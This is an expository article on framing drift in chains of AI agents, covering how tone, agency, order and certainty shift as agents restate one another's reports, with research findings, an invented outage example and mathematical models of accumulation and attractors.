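# Framing drift as facts are restated across chains of cooperating AI agents

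## Agents that restate one another's reports

Framing drift is a change in how an account presents its facts, for example in its tone, emphasis or certainty. It appears as AI agents restate the account one after another, and no change in the facts explains it. An AI agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that carries out a task as part of a larger system, often with tools such as web search or a code editor. Much of what an agent writes goes to another agent, which may have no other record of the work behind it. The message one agent passes to the next is a handoff, and each step in which an agent receives a message and sends on its own version is a hop.

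### Why agents write for other agents

Developers split work among agents partly because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and may answer less well as irrelevant material fills that window. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that has to diagnose a technical fault and also needs a few facts about the customer's order. The order history runs to more than 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A second agent reads the history and passes on the 50 to 100 tokens that the first one needs. According to the guide, multiple agents can also search in parallel, and an agent with a narrow role and few tools is better at picking the right tool. But such systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent would on an equivalent task, partly because agents have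 to summarize their results for one another.

In that example, the order-lookup agent cuts its material to a twentieth or less. To do that, it has to select what to keep and choose words for it, so the design requires restatement.

Anthropic recommends starting with a hierarchy for most uses. Its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a lead agent, or orchestrator, that plans the work, delegates parts of it to subagents and combines what they return. The orchestrator hands off each part with a brief. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's advice that a brief should contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. Each subagent sends back a summary of its findings, and the orchestrator merges these summaries into a final report for the user. A fact that a subagent reads on a web page has therefore been restated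 twice by the time the user sees it. Other systems run as sequences. In a security pipeline that Anthropic describes, a triage agent classifies an alert, a second agent investigates it, and a third uses the findings to decide on the response.

Like reports, briefs can carry framing. An orchestrator that asks a worker who was at fault for an outage has shaped the answer before the worker investigates. Asking for the sequence of events would leave more possible answers open.

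Anthropic warns that a badly divided system is like a "telephone game" in which each handoff degrades fidelity, and that critical details are "often lost or summarized away" after several handoffs through an orchestrator. Both warnings concern missing information, but a message can keep every detail and still give its reader a different impression of what happened.

### What counts as framing

In research on news media, *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some parts of a situation and making them more noticeable, or salient, in a way that favors a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which would treat a civil war abroad as a problem, name communist rebels as its source, condemn their "atheistic aggression" and commend US support for the other side. Placement and repetition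 both raise salience, and what a text leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

Psychologists arrived at a narrower notion of framing by holding the facts constant. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. A second group of 155 people faced the same choice described in deaths, and only 22 percent chose the certain option, now worded as 400 people dying.

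*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of framing from political communication research. An emphasis frame changes which considerations a reader attends to, while an equivalency frame presents the same facts in more positive or more negative terms. An agent that restates a report can do either, but they affect fact recall differently. Fact recall is the share of the original report's atomic facts (single checkable statements, such as a date, a quantity or who did what) that a reader can still recover from a later message. It falls if the agent drops a mitigating circumstance, but stays the same if the agent keeps every fact and only rewords them.

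For agent chains, framing means how an account presents its facts through wording, emphasis, order, grammatical agency (who or what appears as the doer of an action), certainty and tone. This definition is broader than that of Khatiwada and colleagues, who treat emotional tone as separate from framing because a text with neutral sentiment can still be partisan. It is narrower than Entman's in one respect, since it counts the outright omission of a fact as a loss of fact rather than as framing.

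A frame in a text may not affect the reader. Entman argues that salience depends on the reader's existing beliefs as well as on the text. The people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment were mostly students filling in a questionnaire, so we need separate evidence on whether a language model that reads a slanted message reaches a slanted conclusion.

### The transmission chain

To follow an account through many retellings, researchers use transmission chain experiments, which *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) describes as a laboratory analog of the telephone game. The first participant receives a short story and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on. Each participant receives only the previous participant's version, and the researcher records every version.

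The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the design and called it "serial reproduction." In *Experiments on Remembering* (1932), he wanted to study the combined effect of changes made by many people, because a rumor or folk tale takes its final form through many successive retellings. By contrast, in his method of repeated reproduction, one person recalled the same material again and again.

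In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall dispute the common textbook claim that Bartlett showed memory always distorts. Bartlett chose unfamiliar folk stories partly because they could be expected to change a good deal in transmission, and he admitted that the experimental conditions "very greatly favour abbreviation." But he also thought that people take more care in an experiment than in daily life. His theory predicted that material that fits what people already expect should survive more or less intact, and that a text passed down a long chain should settle into a conventional form. How much change a chain produces thus depends on the original text, a caution that also applies to experiments with language models.

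Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, carried the design over to such models. The first model receives a text written by a person, together with an instruction such as "rephrase." Each later model receives the same instruction and the previous model's output. In symbols,

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{LLM}(\text{task}, x_i),$$

where $x_0$ is the original text and $x_i$ the version after $i$ hops. Perez and colleagues ran their chains for 50 hops. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran theirs for 100, with 100 independent chains for each condition. Every agent in their study was a fresh copy of the same model, with the same instruction to share the important parts and no memory of earlier steps, so that the text itself was the only thing that carried over.

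This arrangement isolates the effect of repetition. Because the model and the instruction stay the same along the chain, a difference between the message after one hop and the message after a hundred cannot come from a change of role or task. It can still come from chance, because models' word choices are partly random. The experimenters therefore run many chains from the same starting text, since a systematic tendency, unlike an accident, will show up in most of them.

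Tests of a single restatement can miss such a tendency. Perez and colleagues point out that a bias too small to notice in one output may grow when each output becomes the next input. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews studies of human learners that support the general idea, in which weak individual biases accumulate from one generation to the next. Early hops can also mislead observers about where a chain is heading. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment in which people at first reproduced story details that went against gender stereotypes, but this pattern did not last into later retellings.

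Bartlett's participants wrote from memory, but a language model has the previous message in its context and could copy it word for word. Forgetting therefore does not explain the changes a model makes, and this difference affects any comparison between chains of people and chains of models.

Critics have long complained that a linear chain is unrealistic, since people usually learn from several others. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, agree but argue that the simplicity is useful because it lets experimenters see the effect of one variable at a time. That seems right for studying what repetition does, but it does not help much with predicting how far a particular deployed system will drift, because the agents in such a system have different instructions and tools, and some can go back to the source.

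### An outage report, restated three times

An invented example shows how framing can move while facts stay put. A monitoring agent writes a short report on a service outage, which contains six atomic facts:

1. The payment service was unavailable for 47 minutes.
2. During the outage, 1,200 payments failed.
3. An engineer deployed a configuration change at 14:02.
4. That change caused the outage.
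5. Peer review is optional for such changes.
6. This change did not have peer review.

Three agents then restate the report in turn, each working only from the message before it.

| Message | Text | Grammatical subject of the outage | Changes of order | Changes of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "The payment service was unavailable for 47 minutes, and 1,200 payments failed. The cause was a configuration change that an engineer deployed at 14:02. Peer review is optional for such changes, and this change did not have it." | The payment service | | |
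| After hop 1 | "A configuration change took the payment service down for 47 minutes, and 1,200 payments failed. An engineer deployed the change at 14:02 without peer review, which is optional for such changes." | A configuration change | The cause comes before the outage, and the missing review before the rule that makes it optional | "was unavailable" becomes "took down"; "did not have it" becomes "without" |
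| After hop 2 | "By deploying a configuration change at 14:02 without peer review, an engineer took the payment service down for 47 minutes. In all, 1,200 payments failed. Peer review is optional for such changes." | An engineer | The missing review comes before the outage; the rule drops to a sentence of its own at the end | "and 1,200" becomes "In all, 1,200" |
| After hop 3 | "An engineer skipped peer review, pushed a configuration change at 14:02 and with it knocked out the payment service for 47 minutes. A full 1,200 payments failed. The company does not even require peer review for such changes." | An engineer | The missing review opens the message | "without" becomes "skipped"; "deploying" becomes "pushed"; "took down" becomes "knocked out"; "In all" becomes "A full"; "is optional" becomes "does not even require," with the company as subject |

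All six facts appear in every message, so fact recall is 100 percent throughout. Yet what the source describes as a technical failure has become negligence by the last message. Most of the individual edits look harmless, since putting the cause first and preferring an active verb are ordinary good style. But the rule about peer review, which in the source helps explain why nobody reviewed the change, counts against the company in the last message. In Entman's terms, the source defines a problem and names a cause, and the last message adds a moral judgment and hints at a remedy, compulsory review.

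"Skipped" is the most debatable edit, because it suggests a decision where the source records only an absence. A strict test of whether two accounts contain the same facts has to deal with such words. The direction of the drift is also invented. A real chain might equally turn an angry complaint into a bland notice, and only experiments can show which way models tend to drift.

### Change, build-up and correction

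It would be easy to treat the outage example as a single phenomenon, but it involves three questions that call for different evidence.

Comparing each message with its restatement can show whether the agent changed the framing, provided that the facts stay the same. If the facts differ, a calmer tone may simply mean that the agent left out the alarming ones.

In the example, the slant grows with every hop, but the same final message could have arisen in other ways. The first agent might have introduced the whole slant and the others copied it. Or each agent might have changed the wording slightly in a random direction, in which case some chains would end in blame and others in excuses. A researcher needs the intermediate messages of many chains to tell these cases apart.

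A later agent might restore a neutral account, particularly if it has its own evidence or the job of checking. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) distinguishes resisting change from repairing corruption. In its experiment on relays of agents, a wrong name planted in a message survived three further hops in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the message format. Nothing else in the message could have revealed the right name. But an agent can check slanted wording against the facts in the message, if they come through. An agent that received only the last version of the outage report could still work out that the engineer had broken no rule.

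## Changing the framing while keeping the facts

The last version of the outage report blames an engineer and still contains all six facts of the source. Before counting such a change as framing drift, a researcher needs a test of whether two texts contain the same facts. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, gives one for news articles. Let $F(x)$ be the inventory of atomic facts in a text $x$. A restatement $y$ changes only the framing if its presentation differs from that of $x$ while

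$$F(y) = F(x).$$

This condition is stricter than full fact recall, which is

$$\text{fact recall} = \frac{|F(x) \cap F(y)|}{|F(x)|}.$$

Adding facts does not lower recall. If the last agent had added that the engineer ignored a warning, recall would still be 100 percent, but $F(y)$ would have seven members, and the facts would have changed along with the framing. Liu therefore forbids rewrites that add or delete facts, alter names or quantities, or introduce new causal claims.

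Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded statements express the same fact. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether a fact from one news article also appeared, in any wording, in other outlets' coverage of the same issue, and the judges agreed with one another 83.5 percent of the time. Some of the fact loss that a study reports may therefore be disagreement about whether a reworded statement still expresses the same fact.

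*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser test. A restated claim passes if it answers the same yes-or-no question as the original, even if it adds supporting material. Of about 959,000 restatements in five styles, such as "emotional" and "authoritative," 92 percent passed. The restatements were about 40 percent longer than the originals on average. A restatement that added "experts agree that" could pass, even though those words make a new factual claim about experts. This test is too loose for agent chains, where small additions can accumulate with each restatement.

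### Wording, agency and order

Liu looks for framing in evaluative wording, grammatical agency, and order or prominence. A language model rewrote 60 English news articles, each with 6 to 10 atomic facts, changing one of these three features at a time at three strengths. Liu used the resulting 540 variants to test whether other models could undo a known framing.

Evaluative wording is the easiest framing change to spot. In the outage example, "took down" becomes "knocked out," and 1,200 failed payments become "a full 1,200." The event and the number stay the same, but the new wording shows the writer's attitude.

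The engineer's grammatical role also changes. The source mentions the engineer only in a subordinate clause ("that an engineer deployed at 14:02"), but after the second hop the engineer is the subject of the main clause and takes the service down. The engineer did the same thing in both versions. Linguists who study news reports have found that such grammatical choices affect how responsible a person appears.

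An agent can change the order and prominence of facts without changing their wording. The missing peer review comes last in the source but first in the final message, so a reader of that message learns of the engineer's omission before learning that anything went wrong.

A single edit can change the framing in more than one of these places. "The company does not even require peer review" adds the loaded word "even" and also makes the company the subject, so it is hard to tell which feature affected a reader. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote five versions of the headline for each of 60 news events and asked four Chinese language models to rate each event's severity on a five-point scale. Emotional headlines raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points over a neutral headline, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. But the emotional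 versions also gave an approximate number. If that replaced an exact figure, $F(y)$ no longer equaled $F(x)$, and some of the effect may be due to the number.

### Hard cases

Suppose the outage report had said that the configuration change "probably" caused the outage, and the next agent left out "probably." Both sentences name the same cause and effect, and differ only in how firmly the writer commits to the link. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats expressed certainty as separate from factual accuracy. In agent chains, too, certainty belongs to framing, so dropping a hedge changes the framing. It can also be called a loss of fact, because the two sentences can differ in truth. If the cause turns out to be a hardware fault, the sentence without "probably" was false, while the hedged one may have been a fair reading of the evidence. The classification therefore depends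 on how the researcher writes the inventory. The fact survives the edit if the inventory lists "the change caused the outage," but is lost if it lists "the investigators consider the change the probable cause."

A dropped attribution looks similar. A message reads, "The bridge is unsafe, the councilman said," and the next agent writes, "The bridge is unsafe." *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) calls this attribution drift and found that language models did it when they answered questions about documents, turning concerns that a news article had quoted from a source into their own assertions. Belem and colleagues list phrases such as "according to" among the markers of certainty, which would make this a change of framing, but the argument that a fact has been lost is stronger here. The restatement leaves out who said the bridge is unsafe, which is a checkable fact. It also adds a claim, because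 the original message reported only what the councilman said. A recall test with questions only about the condition of the bridge would miss both changes.

An account can also mislead by leaving out a counterargument, even if every sentence is true. Research on news media usually counts this as framing, and Lai and colleagues measure it as "informational bias." They collected left-leaning, center and right-leaning articles on 1,907 questions, had a language model answer each question from each article alone, and split the answers into about 71,400 atomic facts. Automatic labeling marked about 5,200 of these as likely to sway readers through selection or emphasis. When models then answered from all three articles at once, they repeated such facts from some political sides more than from others.

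Counting omission as framing would make every summary a reframing, because every summary omits something. Lai and colleagues' results illustrate the problem. Four methods for reducing bias worked largely by shortening the answers, and shorter answers contain fewer slanted facts partly because they contain fewer facts of any kind. The narrower definition for agent chains avoids this problem by counting an omitted counterargument as a lost fact. A researcher can then check which side lost more. For example, if a message gives four arguments for a new road and four against, one summary might keep three for and two against, while another keeps four for and one against. Both have a fact recall of 62.5 percent. The first summary keeps 75 percent of the arguments for the road and 50 percent of those against, while the second keeps 100 percent and 25 percent.

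Moving a true fact to the first line is the clearest case of framing, since the facts themselves do not change. The order can still imply a cause. "An engineer deployed a change. The service failed" suggests that the change caused the failure, and the reverse order suggests this less strongly. The outage report already states the cause, so reordering cannot add it, but a report that left the cause open would need a closer check. Facts lower in the message can also be lost if the next agent reads only the top. Zhou and Zhang found that giving models the article body along with the headline reduced the effect of the headline's framing on severity ratings by 54 to 80 percent, but an agent that sees only a headline or subject line does not get this benefit.

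These decisions can change a study's main result. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model summaries of statistical results with instructions that ranged from neutral to "brutally critical," and collected 480 reports. A second model judged separately whether each report had changed the factual conclusion and whether it had changed only the tone. One set of results came from a study too small to support a firm conclusion. For that set, the judge found a factual shift in all 30 reports written under instructions to search hard for signs of significance. Most of these reports correctly declined to claim an effect but wrongly presented the lack of a finding as a credible finding of no effect, when the data could not distinguish the two. This error overstates certainty, so a rule that treats certainty as framing would classify most of the 30 shifts as changes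 of framing instead.

Definitions matter as much when people do the rating. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 people rate news articles for "linguistic bias" on a six-point scale, using one of three definitions of the term. The average rating for the same 300 articles was 3.77 under a definition based on word choice, 3.40 under one based on grammatical agency and 2.97 under one based on demeaning labels. For four language models, the largest gap between definitions was wider, at 1.1 to 1.5 points. Two studies may therefore report different amounts of framing only because they define it differently.

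### How researchers measure framing

The simplest method is to count words from a fixed list, such as emotional words or hedges, and compare the counts before and after a restatement. Ghafouri and Ferrara count phrases such as "some argue" per 100 words to see whether a text still attributes views to someone. Anyone can check such a count, and it comes out the same every time. But word counts cannot detect changes in order, since shuffling a text's sentences leaves every count unchanged, and they detect changes in agency poorly.

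Word counts can also differ from a reader's impression of tone. In Balani and Panda's experiment, one set of results had an apparent effect that a confounding factor explained. Reports on these results averaged 4.6 hedge words under neutral instructions and 5.1 under the critical ones, but the model judge found a shift in tone alone in 7 percent of the neutral reports and 83 percent of the critical ones.

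Sentiment scores, which classify a whole text as positive, negative or neutral, suit product reviews better than incident reports. Both the first and last versions of the outage report describe something bad, so both could count as negative even though the blame has moved to a person. The neutral category can also make labels less reliable. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news coverage of a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two coders agreed poorly when they sorted items into three sentiment classes (kappa 0.37), but well when the classes were reduced to two (0.78). A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

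Human coders can take context into account, but they often disagree about framing. Lai and colleagues' five annotators reached a kappa of 0.46 on whether a fact was slanted. Belem and colleagues' annotators scored about 0.25 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when they judged which of two texts sounded more certain. Wessel and colleagues' raters reached 0.56 on political bias but only 0.17 on linguistic bias, even when they had the same definition. These scores are only roughly comparable because the formulas differ. Averaging ratings over many texts can still reveal a consistent difference, but one person's label on one message is weak evidence.

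Researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4-mini an original and its restatement, unlabeled, and asked which was more certain, then asked again with the order reversed. Its answers correlated with the average human judgment at 0.47, higher than the 0.34 for a typical individual annotator. A model in *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* did better, with a kappa of 0.89 on the stance of news items. But in that study a third analyst had used written rules to settle the coders' disagreements, so the model was matching a codebook rather than the range of readers' reactions.

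A model judge's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one model's scores for 1,600 summaries had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the scores of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Model judges are therefore most useful for comparisons within a study, where the judge and the definition stay fixed, and the absolute rates they produce are less trustworthy.

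### Why fact recall and embedding similarity miss framing

A recall test checks whether facts are present, so it doesn't measure tone. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, relays of a strong model kept at least 97.3 percent of twelve facts after six hops, but the score could have been the same if every message had turned accusatory. When models in Liu's study tried to rewrite the slanted articles neutrally, their scores for preserving facts stayed between 0.83 and 0.84 whether the slant lay in wording, agency or order, while their success in removing it varied. Under the critical instructions, the judge found a shift in tone in 83 percent of Balani and Panda's reports on the confounded data, but no factual shifts.

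Embedding similarity might seem a better candidate, because it compares whole texts. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

A similarity score near 1 often indicates nearly the same words, though it is supposed to indicate nearly the same meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check in a working agent system that raised an alarm when the similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version fell below 0.60. Frias made 56 changes that altered the meaning of instructions, and the check caught none of them. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" was among the changes that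 the check handled worst, which suggests that similarity scores are a poor way to track certainty.

Other embedding models have the same problem with hedges. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a sentence saying that funding "may be available" with one saying it "may very well be available" and finds a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two raises it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also finds that embeddings generally capture hedging poorly. The choice of model matters, and the best two that Frias tested could often tell a reversal from a faithful paraphrase when both shared equally many words with the original. But in ordinary use a faithful paraphrase may share few words with its source, while a slanted copy shares most of them, so a fixed similarity threshold can easily reject the paraphrase and accept the copy.

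### How much one restatement changes

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) presents the largest benchmark for framing in summaries, with 15,499 summaries of BBC news articles by 27 models ranging from small systems to GPT-4 and Claude. A jury of three OpenAI models labeled each summary "Framed" or "Not Framed" by majority vote. An expert then labeled 320 of them, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases, and agreed with the jury at a kappa of about 0.6. The experts found framing in 77.8 percent of the summaries that the jury had labeled framed and in 16.3 percent of those it had labeled not framed.

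Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the jury's counts. If the jury labels a share $p$ of a model's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

$$0.778\,p + 0.163\,(1-p).$$

Every model's rate must therefore lie between 16.3 and 77.8 percent. The correction also assumes that the jury makes the same errors on every model, but 320 examples across 27 models are too few to test this properly.

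Larger models often used framing more often than the people who wrote the reference summaries. The human rate was about 53 percent for political news, which nearly all the more capable models exceeded, and 31 percent for health and science, which many of the larger models exceeded. Models fine-tuned on this kind of summary had lower rates than their base versions, so training seems to matter as well as size.

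These rates measure how often summaries contain framing, not how often the model introduced it, because the article may already have been framed. They also don't control for changes in the facts. In one example, a human-written summary credits a study and lists the animals whose meat South African shops sold as burgers and sausages. The model's version omits the study and the list and refers to a "growing scandal" over meat products, so it differs in both framing and $F$.

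In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older and mostly small models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews, then used GPT-4o-mini to classify the sentiment of each source and its summary. The classification changed for 14.5 to 34.5 percent of the reviews and 21.9 to 26.2 percent of the interviews. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. In interviews, changes from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative were both common, so the models did not simply make everything milder.

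Some of these changes may be classifier errors, since the classifier's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If its errors on a source and on its summary were independent, both labels would be right in only about 85 percent of cases ($0.92^2$), and up to 15 percent of summaries that preserved the sentiment could appear to have changed it. The errors are probably not independent, because a review that is hard to classify is likely to have a hard-to-classify summary. Still, classifier error alone could produce rates close to the lowest ones reported. It is less likely to explain the 34.5 percent for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Embedding similarity was again a poor indicator of changed sentiment in this study. Phi-3-mini changed the sentiment of reviews more than twice as often as Llama-3-8B, but the average similarity between its summaries and their sources was only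 about 0.02 lower.

Editing can also shift tone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays on self-driving cars with revisions by GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models increased positive words by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent, while the students typically changed any emotional category by less than 5 percent. Because both kinds of word increased, a score that subtracts negative words from positive ones would hide part of the change. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. Some edits also altered the essay's conclusion, so not all of the changes were in framing.

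The best recent evidence on changes in framing alone concerns how certain a claim sounds. Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite scientific findings as *New York Times* reporting and to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. Most of the inputs were single sentences, which leave a model little room to drop or add facts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most capable version tested from each company, changed the certainty of 46 to 70 percent of the scientific findings and 19 to 27 percent of the radiology sentences. The request for newspaper style explains part of the higher figure, but human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty only 24 percent of the time by the same measure. All three models raised certainty more often than they lowered it in the radiology paraphrases. Gemini and Claude also mostly raised it in the news rewrites, while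 GPT-5.4 more often lowered it.

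## Accumulation, convergence and random change along a chain

A model that tends to raise the certainty of a claim in one restatement won't necessarily raise it at every later hop. The second agent receives a more confident text than the first did, so it may leave the certainty unchanged or even lower it. Predicting the effect of a chain therefore requires knowing how the change at each hop depends on the message the agent receives.

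### Four patterns of drift

Suppose a researcher scores one aspect of framing, such as expressed confidence, on a numerical scale. Let $m_0$ be the source's score and $m_n$ the score after $n$ hops. "Drift" can then mean four things.

Under a constant push, every agent adds the same amount $b$, whatever it receives:

$$m_n = m_0 + nb.$$

An attractor is a value towards which chains move from different starting points. If each hop keeps a share $k$ of the gap between the message and an attractor $a$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, then

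$$m_n = a + k^n(m_0 - a).$$

Low scores rise, high scores fall, and the changes become smaller as the chain goes on.

Decay applies when the score measures slant and zero is neutral. Each agent passes on only a share $k$ of the slant it receives:

$$m_n = k^n m_0.$$

Mathematically, decay is an attractor at zero slant. It leaves a neutral report neutral and makes a slanted one less slanted, whereas an attractor anywhere else gives a neutral report a slant.

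Finally, the score may wander. Each agent changes it by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The average over many chains then stays at $m_0$, but individual chains spread out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_n) = n\sigma^2.$$

If the typical change at one hop is 0.5 points, the typical distance from the start is 1.1 points after five hops and 2.2 after twenty.

A single equation covers all four patterns. Xu and Griffiths, in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, used it for people who reproduce a quantity from memory:

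$$m_{n+1} = c + k\,m_n + \varepsilon_{n+1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If $k = 1$, the score wanders, with a constant push on top unless $c = 0$. If $k$ is below 1, there is an attractor at $c/(1-k)$, which lies at zero when $c = 0$.

Total distortion can grow linearly along a chain without a constant push in one direction. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) added up the distortion at each step of a series of tool calls and found that the total grew linearly. The distortion at each step is never negative, so the total can't fall, even if the tenth response is no more distorted than the second. In a relay, the relevant quantity is the state of the latest message, not this total.

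### Decay when agents only relay

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) prove a decay result in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* for a chain that passes along one yes-or-no answer. They use "bias" to mean the answer's advantage over guessing, not slant. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has bias $\mu = 2p - 1$.

Suppose each hop reverses the answer with probability $e$. The new probability of being right is $p(1-e) + (1-p)e$, and substituting this into the definition gives a new bias of $(1-2e)\mu$. The factor $\gamma = 1 - 2e$ is the reliability of a hop, so after $L$ hops

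$$\mu_L = \gamma^L \mu_0.$$

If each hop has a 5 percent chance of reversing the answer, reliability per hop is 0.9. An answer that starts out 90 percent likely to be right is then about 74 percent likely to be right after five hops.

The proof assumes that no new evidence enters the chain. Agents with their own evidence may move back towards what that evidence implies, which *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) calls re-anchoring.

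The proof also assumes that reversals are equally likely in both directions, which is doubtful for framing. If agents turn "the engineer was at fault" into a neutral account 10 percent of the time and do the opposite 2 percent of the time, the share of chains carrying the blaming version settles at 0.02/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 17 percent, whichever version the source used. A difference between the rates of two kinds of edit is therefore enough to create an attractor away from the midpoint.

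### Why one starting text is not enough

On a ten-point confidence scale, a hedged text might score 2.4 and an assertive one 7.2. If the attractor lies at 4.4 and each hop keeps 80 percent of a text's distance from it, $0.8^5$, or about a third, of each distance remains after five hops. These scores match those Ghafouri and Ferrara measured in 100-hop chains, where certainty converged on a moderate level, but the 80 percent rate and the other numbers here are invented.

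| Pattern | Hedged text after five hops | Assertive text after five hops | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractor at 4.4, keeping 80 percent of the gap per hop | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Constant push of 0.2 per hop | 3.4 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Wandering, average of many chains | 2.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

A researcher who tested only the hedged text would see confidence rise under both the attractor and the constant push. The size of the rise wouldn't show which one caused it, because a slightly larger push of 0.27 would bring the text to 3.75, almost exactly where the attractor brings it. The two paths would never be more than 0.2 points apart, which noisy scores could easily hide. Testing the assertive text would distinguish them, since the attractor lowers its score to 5.3 while the larger push raises it to about 8.5.

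Random change can also look like a trend in a single chain. If the typical random change is 0.5 points per hop, about one in nine randomly changing chains would rise as far in five hops as the attractor raises the hedged text.

Comparing two starting points can still mislead a researcher who looks only at the end of a long chain. A push of 0.2 per hop takes the assertive text to the top of the scale in 14 hops and the hedged text in 38. After that both score 10, as they would if they had converged on an attractor there. The early hops would show that the gap between them stays the same until the assertive text reaches the top.

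### Estimating an attractor

Perez and colleagues estimated attractors by comparing the start and end of their 50-hop chains. For each combination of model, task and text property, they fitted a straight line:

$$m_{50} = I + s\,m_0.$$

Here $I$ is the intercept and $s$ is the slope, which measures how much of a difference between two starting texts remains at the end. If the same relation held for another 50 hops, the final text would become the new starting text:

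$$m_{100} = I + s\,m_{50} = I + sI + s^2 m_0.$$

After $r$ blocks of 50 hops,

$$m_{50r} = I(1 + s + \dots + s^{r-1}) + s^r m_0.$$

The sum in brackets equals $(1-s^r)/(1-s)$. Writing $\ell = I/(1-s)$ turns the equation into

$$m_{50r} = \ell + s^r(m_0 - \ell).$$

When the absolute value of $s$ is below 1, $s^r$ shrinks towards zero and the score approaches $\ell$, whatever its starting value. Perez and colleagues call $\ell$ the position of the attractor and $1 - s$ its strength. A strength of 0 means differences between starting texts remain in full, and a strength of 1 means the starting score has no effect on the final one.

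The same method works on the invented example. Over five hops, the pull toward the attractor reduces a gap of 4.8 points to 1.57, so the slope is 0.33. The intercept is 2.96, and 2.96/(1 − 0.33) gives the attractor, 4.4. Under the constant push of 0.2, the slope is exactly 1, so the formula would divide by zero and there is no attractor.

Strength depends on the length of the chain, so the published values are easy to misread. If the pull is the same at every hop, then $s = k^{50}$, and a strength of 0.5 means that each hop closes only about 1.4 percent of the gap. At that rate, three handoffs would close about 4 percent. The attractor's position is also uncertain when the pull is weak. With an intercept of 0.22, raising the slope from 0.95 to 0.96 moves the attractor from 4.4 to 5.5.

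### The experiment by Perez and colleagues

The experiment used six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The 20 starting texts were written by people (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments) and chosen to cover a wide range of scores. The models had three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Five chains were run for every combination of model, text and task, which produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

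Software scored each text on four properties. Toxicity was the estimated probability that the language was rude or disrespectful. Positivity ran from −1 to 1. A readability formula estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need, and length was the number of characters.

Every combination had a slope between −1 and 1, so each had an attractor in the formal sense. Even a slope only slightly below 1 meets that criterion, so the differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were stronger for continuing a text than for rephrasing it, by 0.22 to 0.42 on the strength scale (a 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference). Taking inspiration from a text produced attractors of intermediate strength.

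To check whether freedom was the reason, the researchers told Llama-3-8B to change a text by different amounts, from "very minor" to "radical". The more freedom it had, the stronger the attraction was for every property except length.

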